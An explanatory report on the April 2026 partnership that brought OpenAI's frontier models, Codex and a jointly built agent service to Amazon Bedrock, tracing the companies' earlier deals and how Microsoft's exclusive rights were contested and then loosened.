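# The April 2026 AWS–OpenAI partnership that put OpenAI's models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock

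## What did Amazon and OpenAI announce on April 28, 2026?

On April 28, 2026, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced three offerings on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models. AWS would start selling access to OpenAI's most capable models. Customers would also be able to run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on models hosted by AWS, and use a jointly developed service for building AI agents. All three offerings began as limited previews, open only to selected customers. The day before, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud.

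### AWS, Bedrock and two ways to reach a model

AWS rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Instead of buying servers, a company can run its website, databases and internal programs in Amazon's data centers and pay for what it uses. This was a strange idea when AWS started in 2006. Matt Garman, now its chief executive, told the technology newsletter Stratechery that it took a long time to explain why a bookseller should provide anyone's computing. Today AWS's customers include global banks, health care agencies and governments.

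AWS groups its data centers into geographic areas called Regions, and customers can keep their requests and data within a Region. AWS often brings a service to some Regions before others. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models became available in the Northern Virginia Region on June 11 (AWS, 2026).

Bedrock is the part of AWS that supplies AI models. It offers more than 100 models from developers that include Anthropic, DeepSeek and Amazon itself, according to AWS's *Overview* of the service. A customer picks a model and sends it text through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and AWS manages the machines. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it is usually measured and billed by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Bedrock had lacked OpenAI's frontier models. The industry uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable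 general models available at a given time.

A company can also use OpenAI's models directly by opening an account with OpenAI, sending requests to its API and paying its bill. If the company uses Bedrock instead, AWS checks that the sender has permission, runs the model, returns the answer and adds the charge to the company's AWS bill. The model is OpenAI's in both cases, but the two routes differ in who runs it, whose security rules apply and whom the company contacts when something breaks.

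Those differences matter a lot to a large company. *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026), AWS's short official notice, lists the controls that would cover OpenAI's models from the start. They include permissions for employees and programs (IAM), network connections that avoid the public internet (PrivateLink), encryption, and a log of activity (CloudTrail). A company already on AWS has usually configured all of these for its other software.

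Many large customers also have a financial reason to prefer one supplier. They sign an AWS commitment, a contract to spend a set sum on AWS over a period, usually in return for a discount. Spending on OpenAI's models and Codex through Bedrock can count toward that sum, so a company with money left in its commitment can try OpenAI's models without finding a new budget or negotiating with a new vendor.

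### The event and the three offerings

The companies presented all this at "What's Next with AWS", an invitation-only event in downtown San Francisco. Garman shared the stage with Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, who had joined four months earlier after running the workplace messaging company Slack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared only in a recorded video, saying that his "schedule got taken away" from him. The technology news site GeekWire took this as a reference to the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which was opening in Oakland. AWS also announced a desktop app for Amazon Quick, an AI assistant for office work, and expanded Amazon Connect into four products for supply chains, hiring, customer service and health care (AWS, 2026).

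The simplest of the three offerings was access to OpenAI's models on Bedrock, where customers can compare them with models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Amazon on the same task before choosing. Amazon (2026) promised that customers would have no additional infrastructure to configure and "no new security model to learn".

The second was Codex, a coding agent that reads, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps toward a goal set by a person. OpenAI (2026) said that more than 4 million people were using it every week, some of them for research, briefs and slide decks as well as code. They use it through a desktop app, a command-line tool or an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. With the new offering, customers could keep using those applications but sign in with AWS credentials and have Bedrock run the model.

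The third, Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, is for companies that want to build agents. A model on its own takes in text and returns text. To carry out a long task, it also needs a harness, which is software that provides tools, memory, permissions and a loop to keep it working. Garman told Stratechery that until then every customer had to assemble these pieces itself. Managed Agents combines OpenAI's models with OpenAI's harness and runs them inside the customer's AWS environment, where each agent has its own identity and logs each action. AgentCore, an existing set of AWS components for building agents with any model, provides the default computing environment. The companies had promised the service in February under the name "Stateful Runtime Environment".

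Altman and Garman clearly cared most about this third product. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI was building it exclusively with Amazon. He hoped that in a year people would talk more about it than about finally getting OpenAI's models through AWS.

That interview took place on Friday, April 24, three days before Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new terms. The interviewer said he didn't think OpenAI was allowed simply to offer its models on AWS, and Altman accepted his description of Managed Agents as something different, with the models packaged inside an AWS service. On Tuesday, Amazon and OpenAI announced direct access to the models too. Managed Agents runs its inference on Bedrock and so needed the models there anyway, which makes the quick addition less surprising. Garman also told the journalist Alex Heath that the partnership had been in motion for "the last six to nine months"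 (Heath 2026, *How Amazon got OpenAI back*).

### What customers could use that day

The two companies described the launch slightly differently. OpenAI wrote that it was launching its models on Bedrock, "including our best frontier model GPT‑5.5", and that customers could now build with them. AWS wrote on its blog that GPT-5.5 and the earlier GPT-5.4 "will be available in preview", which leaves the date open.

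Garman gave more exact timing on stage, saying that GPT-5.4 was available in preview immediately and GPT-5.5 was coming soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Fierce Network's *AWS seizes on Microsoft's OpenAI breakup with enterprise play* gives the wait for GPT-5.5 as "the coming weeks", and Heath, who interviewed Garman at the event, also reports that GPT-5.4 came first. A Bloomberg report, which Transport Topics reprinted as *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Models After Microsoft Ends Exclusivity*, similarly says that some recent models would be available that day and the most powerful ones "in the next couple of weeks".

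So customers could use GPT-5.4 on April 28, but not GPT-5.5. SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI's AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026) included GPT-5.5 in the lineup without mentioning a delay. But Garman runs the business that had to deliver the model, and he had good reason to announce the newer one if it was ready. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only the week before.

Even GPT-5.4 was not open to everyone. Most customers had to fill out a form, although Dresser told the audience that building with OpenAI on AWS was now "as easy as a click of a button". AWS invited them to register for updates, and OpenAI put up an access request page, where it wrote that customers would "soon" be able to use the three offerings. Quartz (2026) reported that the companies expected to open the models and Codex to all AWS customers within weeks. Neither company said in its announcement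 how many customers already had access.

AWS typically launches a product in stages. In a limited preview, AWS chooses who takes part. A public preview is open to anyone who accepts that the service is unfinished. At general availability, AWS considers the service ready for full production use and supports it at that level. The models and Codex became generally available in June, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* still describe the agent service as a preview.

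The difference is contractual as well as technical. In its Service Terms, in the version of May 11, 2026, AWS sets out what a customer accepts in any preview:

- AWS makes no service level agreement, which is the usual promise about how reliably a service will run.
- Unless AWS tells the customer otherwise, the preview is for evaluation, and the customer should not process sensitive data with it.
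- AWS may change the service, suspend it or end a customer's access at any time, and it does not promise that a finished version will ever appear.
- When a finished version does appear, access to the preview ends, and the customer's content may not carry over.
- If something goes wrong, AWS's liability stops at what the customer paid for the preview over the previous 12 months.

Under these terms, a bank in the preview could test GPT-5.4 on invented loan applications. It could not prudently run real applications through the model or build a service for its own clients on it. The terms also treat information about a preview, including what customers observe in their tests, as confidential to AWS, so independent reports on how well the three offerings worked in their first weeks are hard to find.

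### Why a company would want the models on AWS

Garman argued that the deal made sense because customers were already on AWS. "Their production applications run in AWS. Their data is in AWS," he said at the event, adding that they trusted its security. For years, AWS had forced them "to go to other places" to get OpenAI's best models, and, in Fierce Network's account, "they didn't like that".

An AI model is most useful to a company when it can work with the company's own contracts, customer database and code. If those are stored on AWS and the model runs elsewhere, the company has to connect the two, decide what data may pass between them, and get its security and legal departments to approve another supplier. Garman told Stratechery that customers want agents to learn about their data, applications and operating environment, and that each customer previously had to do this integration on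 its own. With the model inside AWS, an agent can log in to a database without leaving the customer's virtual private cloud, an isolated part of AWS that the customer controls.

He particularly emphasized that companies like what powerful agents promise but worry about a "company-ending event" if one goes wrong. A cautious company may be willing to adopt agents sooner if they are confined to a boundary it already understands, with permissions like those it gives its other software. This is a sales argument, but a reasonable one. It applies most to agents, which take actions, and much less to a program that sends a model a paragraph to summarize.

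Garman acknowledged in the same interview that some AWS customers were already building agents on AWS with OpenAI's models by calling OpenAI directly. He agreed that it was "a very common pattern" for startups to keep their ordinary computing on AWS and get their AI from OpenAI. The new arrangement mainly gives a small company with few rules about suppliers a simpler bill, but it does more for a bank or a hospital group, where each new supplier can mean months of review.

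Some AWS customers had taken their AI work to Microsoft. Bloomberg's example was Superhuman, the writing-software company formerly known as Grammarly and a longtime AWS customer. AWS wanted that kind of business back. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) quotes Garman saying in a television interview that the models were "something that our customers have asked for, for a really long time". When the Stratechery interviewer suggested that the whole deal might simply be a response to this demand, both executives agreed that the demand was real but insisted that the jointly built agent service was more important.

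These accounts of demand come from the people selling the product. Dan Salmon, an analyst at New Street Research, was more careful in a note to investors that Fierce Network quoted. He thought AWS stood to gain more than any other cloud provider from the end of Microsoft's exclusivity, but mainly because OpenAI itself needs so much computing power. He thought it was still an open question whether AWS customers who had been using OpenAI's models through Microsoft would move that work to AWS.

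## What business had OpenAI and Amazon done together before?

Amazon and OpenAI had been in contact for almost three years before the April launch. The earliest known sign is a mutual nondisclosure agreement dated May 23, 2023, which GeekWire found mentioned in the securities filings on Amazon's investment in OpenAI. Companies usually sign such agreements before exchanging confidential information, so the two were evidently in talks, but the filings don't identify the subject. Four months later, Amazon made its first investment in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, worth $4 billion.

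The companies' public dealings began in August 2025, when AWS started offering two OpenAI models that anyone may copy and run. That November, OpenAI agreed to rent $38 billion of computing power from AWS. In February 2026, the companies agreed to build and sell products together, but AWS customers still could not use OpenAI's frontier models through Bedrock.

### Two open-weight models, August 2025

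On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and AWS announced the same day that both were on Bedrock. They were the first OpenAI models available from Amazon, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025).

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to a given text. The larger of these two models has roughly 120 billion weights. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without involving its developer. OpenAI keeps the weights of its frontier models secret, so customers can only send those models requests and get answers back. But the gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning that OpenAI published their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives the license as Apache 2.0, which lets people use,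 change and resell the models without paying OpenAI.

AWS could offer these models because it could load the published files onto its own machines and charge customers for the computing. To sell a frontier model, AWS would have needed OpenAI to share the secret weights or run the model for it, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft ruled out such a sale at the time.

The open license also meant AWS had no advantage over anyone else. Microsoft and Google added the models to their own clouds within days, as AWSInsider (2025) reported. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's open weight models gain AWS distribution* lists 14 services and programs for getting or running the models, some of which work on a personal computer.

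The models were useful but not OpenAI's best. OpenAI said the larger one performed close to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, on core reasoning tests. The larger model can run on a single high-end AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, about what a decent laptop has.

AWS offered customers two ways to use OpenAI's open-weight models. On Bedrock, AWS ran the models and customers sent requests, at first only to the Oregon Region. On SageMaker JumpStart, another AWS service, customers chose the machines, deployed a model on them and could train it further on their own data. Bedrock also accepted requests in the format of OpenAI's API, as AWS (2025) showed with sample code. Developers could therefore switch a program from OpenAI's service to AWS by changing the address, the key and the model name. Two weeks after the launch, AWS stopped requiring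 customers to turn on access to the models, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models* (2025).

By November, OpenAI (2025) counted thousands of customers for these models on Bedrock, including Peloton and Thomson Reuters, but it did not report how much those customers used them. Trying a model on Bedrock takes a few minutes, so the number of customers is weak evidence of heavy use. It does suggest that many AWS customers were curious about OpenAI's models even when the best ones weren't available there.

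### The $38 billion computing contract, November 2025

On November 3, 2025, the companies announced a contract under which OpenAI would pay AWS $38 billion over seven years to use its data centers. The month before, Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI was free to buy it from other providers.

The contract covers hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips. These combine graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in AI, with a general-purpose processor. AWS groups them into what it calls UltraServers and connects them on one network. A large model does not fit on one chip, so many chips each hold a part of it and constantly exchange results. A slow network leaves these expensive chips idle. OpenAI can also expand to tens of millions of ordinary processors for agents, which do not need a GPU for some of their work,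 such as running programs and searching files.

OpenAI could use all this to answer ChatGPT users and to train new models. The contract made OpenAI a customer of AWS, but it gave AWS's other customers no new models to use. In its announcement, OpenAI only pointed them to the open-weight models already on Bedrock.

The $38 billion contract averages about $5.4 billion a year over seven years, but the early payments are probably smaller because the companies expected OpenAI's use to grow. OpenAI had just made a much larger commitment to Microsoft, promising to buy a further $250 billion of services from its cloud, Azure.

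OpenAI began using AWS's capacity immediately. The companies aimed to deploy all of it before the end of 2026, with the option to expand in 2027 and later. If they are on schedule, the last of the chips should be going into service about now.

### What the companies agreed in February 2026

The agreement of February 27, 2026 went much further, because it gave AWS something of OpenAI's to sell. In the announcement that Amazon and OpenAI (2026) both published, the companies set out these terms, alongside Amazon's plan to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI:

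- OpenAI would spend another $100 billion on AWS over eight years, and would use about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.
- The companies would jointly build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for AI agents and offer it on Bedrock.
- AWS would be the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run teams of AI agents.
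- OpenAI and Amazon would develop customized models for the applications that Amazon offers its own customers.

The contracts behind this list are not public. GeekWire found that the filings refer to a Joint Collaboration Agreement and a cloud services deal, both signed that day, but include neither. The announcement leaves out details that a customer or investor would want, such as how long the exclusivity lasts and what OpenAI owes if it uses less than 2 gigawatts.

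Constellation Research's *Amazon, OpenAI forge multi-faceted partnership* argued that OpenAI needed Amazon's distribution. Companies mostly bought OpenAI's models through Azure, while Anthropic's were on the three biggest clouds, and Anthropic had lately been "running circles around OpenAI" with products for businesses. On Amazon's side, chief executive Andy Jassy said that many developers and companies were "eager to run services powered by OpenAI models on AWS".

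### Trainium and the 2 gigawatts

The additional $100 billion brought OpenAI's total commitment to AWS to $138 billion. The added money averages $12.5 billion a year, more than twice the yearly rate of the November contract. The expansion includes the Trainium capacity, but the companies did not say what share of the money is for it.

Data center operators often measure AI computing by the electricity it draws, since one chip may do several times the work of another. Two gigawatts is about the output of two large nuclear power plants. Trainium is meant to be a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's chips, and Amazon needs large customers to prove it. Anthropic was already training its models on Trainium, so OpenAI became the second major AI developer to commit to it. Constellation Research believes the two companies together guarantee more demand for AWS's chips.

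Trainium gives OpenAI a second source of chips but also creates extra work, because software written for Nvidia's chips does not automatically run well on others. Amazon has built tools to reduce that work, including one that lets developers run existing code in PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework, without rewriting it.

Some of the capacity was also meant for the new agent environment and OpenAI Frontier. OpenAI would therefore rent chips from AWS partly to serve customers AWS had found for it.

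The commitment covers two generations of chips, Trainium3 and Trainium4, and Trainium4 has not launched yet. At its annual re:Invent conference on December 1, 2026, AWS said that Trainium4 had already exceeded its performance goals ahead of a 2027 launch (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). A Chinese report from the conference, 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), puts the launch in the second half of 2027 and says that Amazon expects Trainium4 to have ten times the computing power of Trainium3. So OpenAI cannot have received the Trainium4 part of its capacity and will wait at least another half a year for it.

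OpenAI seems to be using Trainium already. Bloomberg reported in late November that most Trainium chips in AWS's data centers serve Bedrock and a handful of large customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This account of Bloomberg's report comes from Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026), which relied on another outlet's summary. The article gives no figure for OpenAI's share, so it doesn't show how much of the 2 gigawatts is running.

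Limited chip supply could cause delays. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chipmaking, said it was difficult to secure enough supply for the next Trainium chip, according to the same report. The main constraint is the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity to make this type of chip. Demand is a longer-term concern for Amazon, since both OpenAI and Anthropic are developing their own chips.

### The Stateful Runtime Environment

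Until then, developers had mostly reached OpenAI's models through a stateless API, which handles each request separately, so a program has to resend any earlier information the model needs. This works well for translating a paragraph but is awkward for an agent that spends three days checking a company's invoices, because the customer's own software has to keep track of which invoices the agent has read, what it found and which systems it is allowed to open.

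In a stateful environment, the service keeps this information itself. The companies promised that developers could keep context, remember earlier work, use software tools and data sources, and run programs, all connected to AgentCore and the customer's other AWS services. The distinction was also contractual. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that Azure would remain the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's stateless APIs.

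Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, expected the environment to create "substantial stickiness for AWS". That seems right. A company that only sends text to a model and receives text back can switch models fairly easily, but moving agents takes much more work if their memory and permissions are stored in one cloud. Mueller also said that some developers would have preferred such an environment with Anthropic's Claude.

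In February, the companies said they expected to launch the environment "in the next few months". It entered limited preview in April under a new name, Bedrock Managed Agents. By December 1, it was in public preview but not yet generally available, according to OpenAI (2026).

### OpenAI Frontier

OpenAI Frontier is a software platform, distinct from OpenAI's frontier models, that companies use to build, deploy and manage teams of agents that work across their business systems. The agents share context, so a sales agent and a support agent, for example, can draw on the same information about a client. The platform includes controls on what the agents may do, and companies do not have to manage the machines it runs on.

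"Exclusive third-party cloud distribution" means that AWS is the only outside cloud company that may sell Frontier, though OpenAI can still sell it itself. GeekWire pointed out that Frontier would continue to run on Microsoft's Azure, so AWS had the right to sell a product hosted by its main competitor. Customers who wanted to keep everything inside AWS could not do that with Frontier, although they might still like having the purchase on their AWS bill.

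There is little sign that AWS has started selling Frontier. The product does not appear in Amazon's running log of OpenAI launches on AWS, which covers April 28 to September 8, 2026, or in the list in Haranas (2026), *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’*, published on November 20. Haranas presents only a selection, so the omission is not proof, but one would expect an article about OpenAI's sales through other clouds to mention the one product that AWS alone may distribute.

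On November 9, 2026, OpenAI also began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organizations, through AWS Marketplace, an online store where AWS customers buy other companies' software. The subscription includes Codex, and eligible spending counts toward the customer's AWS commitment, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*. The terms announced in February did not include this offering.

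AWS's exclusivity has also proved narrow. Google Cloud customers have been able to buy OpenAI's frontier models and Codex through Google's marketplace since October 2026, Haranas reports, and Oracle sells U.S. customers access to OpenAI's API, Codex and ChatGPT Work.

### Models for Amazon's own applications

Amazon's developers already had Nova, the company's own family of models. Under the February agreement, they would also get OpenAI models they could tailor for products and agents that serve Amazon's customers directly. GeekWire noted that the filing does not mention the voice assistant Alexa, the obvious candidate for such models.

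Since the February announcement, the companies have described how Amazon's staff use OpenAI's products. By August 11, AWS's security teams were using two specialized OpenAI models to find and fix software vulnerabilities. On December 1, OpenAI wrote that AWS engineers use Codex to build internal tools and move code changes through review. These are not the uses described in the February announcement. No shopping, voice or other consumer application that runs on a customized OpenAI model appears in Amazon's log.

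### The missing item

The February terms did not include ordinary access to OpenAI's frontier models through Bedrock, yet AWS has delivered far more of that access than of anything those terms did include. After the first models went into full service in June, AWS added the three GPT-5.6 models on July 9, two cybersecurity models for approved customers on August 11, and GPT-6 Astra on September 8. Customers can call each of these models directly. In February, only Microsoft's cloud had the right to offer that kind of access.

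## Why could Amazon not sell these models earlier, and what changed?

Amazon could not sell OpenAI's frontier models because OpenAI had given Microsoft the exclusive right to sell them through a cloud. Microsoft's exclusive rights date back to 2019, and the one that blocked Amazon remained in place after Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract twice in 2025. Microsoft gave up that right on April 27, 2026. By then, Amazon and OpenAI had designed a product that they believed the right did not cover.

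### Microsoft's rights from 2019 on

AWS was OpenAI's first cloud supplier. In 2016, OpenAI had a deal for $50 million of computing on AWS for $10 million, according to court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit that GeekWire reviewed. Microsoft then offered to donate $50 million of computing over three years, and that November OpenAI made Microsoft's cloud, Azure, its main one. The arrangement was not yet exclusive, and when Microsoft later turned down a project to train AI for the video game Dota 2 as too expensive, OpenAI took the work to Google.

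In July 2019, Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, and in return received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that month that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure's revenue. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns did not limit what Azure could earn from it as a fast-growing customer. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023.

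A 2019 start date for OpenAI's exclusivity with Microsoft is better supported, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates it to 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, also found that the exclusivity started in 2019 and that the companies "reaffirmed" it in 2023, according to Thurrott's *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups*. Both companies told the FTC that the exclusivity was separate from Microsoft's investment, but several other sources told the agency that the two were linked, which is more plausible.

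At the start of 2025, Microsoft's rights covered three different things:

- **Computing.** OpenAI had to use Azure to train and run its models.
- **Sales.** Azure was the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's API. OpenAI could also sell access itself, but the models still ran on Azure.
- **Technology.** Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products, such as its assistant Copilot.

The sales right kept OpenAI's frontier models off Bedrock. Even if AWS had been free to rent OpenAI any number of chips, it could not have let its own customers send requests to a model running on them.

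Microsoft loosened the computing right first. In January 2025, as OpenAI was launching its Stargate data center project, the companies agreed to give Microsoft a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could get it elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft (2025) wrote that the OpenAI API would remain exclusive to Azure and that the key terms would hold until the contract ended in 2030.

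### The October 2025 restructuring

Later that year, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its investment gave it the right to approve "Major Decisions". Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that this right covered the change.

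The companies signed a memorandum of understanding in September and announced a final agreement on October 28, 2025. Microsoft supported the restructuring and came out of it with about 27 percent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI received more freedom to work with others. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) set out these changes:

- Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.
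- OpenAI could develop some products jointly with other companies. If the result was an "API product", only Azure could host it. Any cloud could host a "non-API" product.
- OpenAI could give US national security customers access to its API on any cloud.
- OpenAI could release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria.

OpenAI used its new freedom on computing six days later, when it announced its $38 billion contract with AWS. But its API stayed exclusive to Azure for ordinary customers, so AWS could now in principle serve OpenAI's frontier models to an intelligence agency but not to a bank.

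The exclusivity would last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI would declare that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. AWS therefore could not know how long it would have to wait.

The announcement also did not define "API product". Programs reach nearly all cloud services through an API of some kind, including services that run agents. The permission to build non-API products with Amazon would allow very little if the term covered all of these services, but quite a lot if it covered only direct access to a model.

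### A stateless request and a stateful one

In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced the Stateful Runtime Environment, which tested this gap. Two requests from an imaginary online store show how the product differs from a stateless API.

The store first wants to sort its mail. Its program sends a customer's email to OpenAI's API with an instruction to label it as an order, a question or a complaint. The model returns the word "complaint", and the exchange is over. To then find out which product the customer is unhappy with, the program has to send the email again.

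The store then wants an agent to resolve a complaint about a damaged dishwasher. The agent looks up the order and asks the customer for a photograph, which arrives the next day. The store's rules require a manager to approve any refund over $500, so the agent asks for approval and waits again. On the third day it issues the refund and closes the case. Throughout, something has to keep track of the order number, the photograph, the pending approval and which of the store's systems the agent may use.

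With a stateless API, the store's own developers have to write the software that does this. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists what they must work out: how to store the state, call tools, handle errors and safely resume a long task. In the new environment, AWS and OpenAI would provide that software.

To the store, these are clearly two different products, but technically they differ much less. The model still only takes in text and returns text. At each step of the dishwasher case, the environment has to gather what the agent knows so far, send it to the model and get back the next action. The case might take a dozen such exchanges, each much like the request to label an email.

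### Did the agent environment break Microsoft's exclusivity?

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to settle the matter on February 27, the day of the Amazon announcement. In a joint statement on Microsoft's blog, they reserved "stateless" APIs for Azure, using a word that does not appear in the October announcement. They also specified that Azure would host any stateless API calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from a collaboration between OpenAI and Amazon.

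That same day, OpenAI wrote that the new environment would run "natively in Amazon Bedrock". Both statements could be true in two ways. The environment might run on AWS but send its requests to a model on Azure. Or the companies might not count exchanges inside the environment as stateless API calls, in which case the model could run on AWS too.

OpenAI held that its agreement with Microsoft restricted only stateless access. According to TechSpot, it also maintained that it could build new products with other companies as long as the products were not primarily offered as APIs. Some outside observers accepted this view. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that the distinction between stateful and stateless "also serves a legal purpose" and that a runtime environment falls outside Microsoft's right. Runtime's *AWS and OpenAI get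 stateful; ServiceNow goes to work* also attributed the distinction's importance to Microsoft's exclusive right to deliver traditional API calls.

Microsoft apparently disagreed. On March 18, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon, but that the companies were in talks to avoid a lawsuit. The newspaper quoted an unnamed source close to Microsoft as saying of the contract, "We will sue them if they breach it." Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Tanna's *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*.

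According to Neowin's *Microsoft is threatening to sue OpenAI over its $50 billion Amazon deal*, which recounts the newspaper's story, Microsoft objected on technical grounds. It argued that no one could practically build a business system of this size without underlying stateless API calls, whatever Amazon and OpenAI called the result. In the dishwasher example, Microsoft would say that each of the dozen exchanges with the model belonged on Azure.

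Accounts of the report differ on which product was in dispute. Tanna writes that the dispute was mainly about OpenAI Frontier, the platform for managing teams of agents that AWS had won the right to distribute. TechSpot writes that it was mainly about the Stateful Runtime Environment. The technical argument fits the runtime environment much better, since Microsoft and OpenAI had already agreed that Azure would keep hosting Frontier.

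Microsoft was probably right about the engineering, but it might still have lost the case. A contract can restrict what a company sells without restricting every step inside the product. The October announcement set separate rules for API and non-API products, which suggests a restriction of that kind. OpenAI could have argued that the store was buying a working agent and never had direct access to the model.

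Microsoft's best evidence was the February statement, which covered any stateless calls that "result from" the Amazon collaboration. That wording is broad enough to include calls a customer never sees. But Microsoft also said in the statement that its agreements "always contemplated" such partnerships and that it was excited to see what Amazon and OpenAI would build, which would be awkward to explain to a judge three weeks later. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft executives believed the plan violated the spirit, "if not the letter", of the agreement, which suggests they were not completely confident that it violated the letter.

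Responding publicly to the report, Microsoft said it was confident that OpenAI understood the importance of "living up to" its legal obligations. TechSpot pointed out that Microsoft did not deny considering a lawsuit. Microsoft had not sued over the Amazon deal by the time it and OpenAI changed their contract, so no court decided who was right.

### Dresser's memo

OpenAI's frustration with the restriction became public in April, when CNBC obtained a memo that chief revenue officer Denise Dresser had sent employees on the 12th. She called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but wrote that it had also "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many of them was Bedrock.

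Dresser described customer demand since the February announcement as "frankly staggering". She wrote that OpenAI was working hard to turn AWS into a "scaled distribution channel", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft declined to comment to Axios.

Dresser was a sales chief rallying her staff, so she had every reason to make demand sound large, and she apparently gave no figures. The companies had also not yet launched the agent environment, so customers were interested in a product they could not use. Her complaint about Microsoft is more informative, because she felt that the partnership was holding OpenAI back even though OpenAI could already sell AWS customers a product for running agents, if its reading of the contract was correct.

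When she wrote the memo, Azure was still the exclusive host of OpenAI's core APIs, according to GeekWire. Microsoft was also entitled to part of the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds, so it stood to earn money even from the Amazon deal it was reportedly thinking of fighting.

### An agent service designed for the old rules

Amazon and OpenAI had fitted their agent service closely to the restriction, as an April 24 interview by Stratechery's Ben Thompson shows. After Sam Altman agreed that the service was distinct from Azure's direct API access, Thompson asked whether the contracts scoped this correctly and whether it would cause problems later. Altman answered that things would "evolve over time" but that he felt "very good about this as a way to start". He still called the product by the initials of its old name, Stateful Runtime Environment, though it was about to launch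 as Bedrock Managed Agents.

AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the service would use OpenAI's models through Bedrock, running partly on Amazon's Trainium chips and partly on graphics processors. So the companies were not planning to send each step of an agent's work to Azure and back. They must have believed either that these exchanges were not stateless API calls or that Microsoft would soon stop objecting.

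The second possibility is hard to rule out. Large companies rarely negotiate an amendment like this over a weekend, and Altman may well have known on Friday what Microsoft and OpenAI would announce on Monday. His remark that things would evolve is consistent with this. But Amazon and OpenAI had promised the product in February, when AWS had no right to sell direct access to the models, and they were still explaining it in the terms of the old contract four days before the launch.

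Late on Sunday, Thompson heard that Microsoft would announce something the next morning, and he wondered whether it might be "a preemptive lawsuit".

### The terms of April 27

OpenAI and Microsoft removed the obstacle by amending their agreement. Both companies announced that OpenAI could now serve "all its products to customers across any cloud provider" (OpenAI, 2026). It therefore no longer mattered for Amazon whether a request was stateless.

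Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". The announcement does not define the term or set a minimum share of OpenAI's computing that Azure must supply. OpenAI's contract to buy $250 billion of Azure services gives the term some practical meaning, but other clouds can now sell the same models.

Microsoft also kept a head start. New OpenAI products go to Azure before any other cloud, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Taken literally, this requires both conditions, so Microsoft could keep its head start on a product by showing that it was able to support it, even if it didn't want to. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reads the exception more naturally, as applying when Microsoft is either unable or unwilling.

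The companies did not say how long Azure's head start lasts. If a product can appear on Bedrock an hour after Azure, the term barely affects Amazon. A gap of several months would matter a great deal, since customers want the newest models. The companies also did not explain how the rule applies to Bedrock Managed Agents, which OpenAI is building exclusively with Amazon. They may regard the service as an Amazon product, or Microsoft may have chosen not to support what the service needs.

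Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, so it can keep building them into Copilot. But the license is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can now give Amazon or anyone else similar rights. As recently as February, Microsoft had emphasized its "exclusive license and access" to OpenAI's intellectual property.

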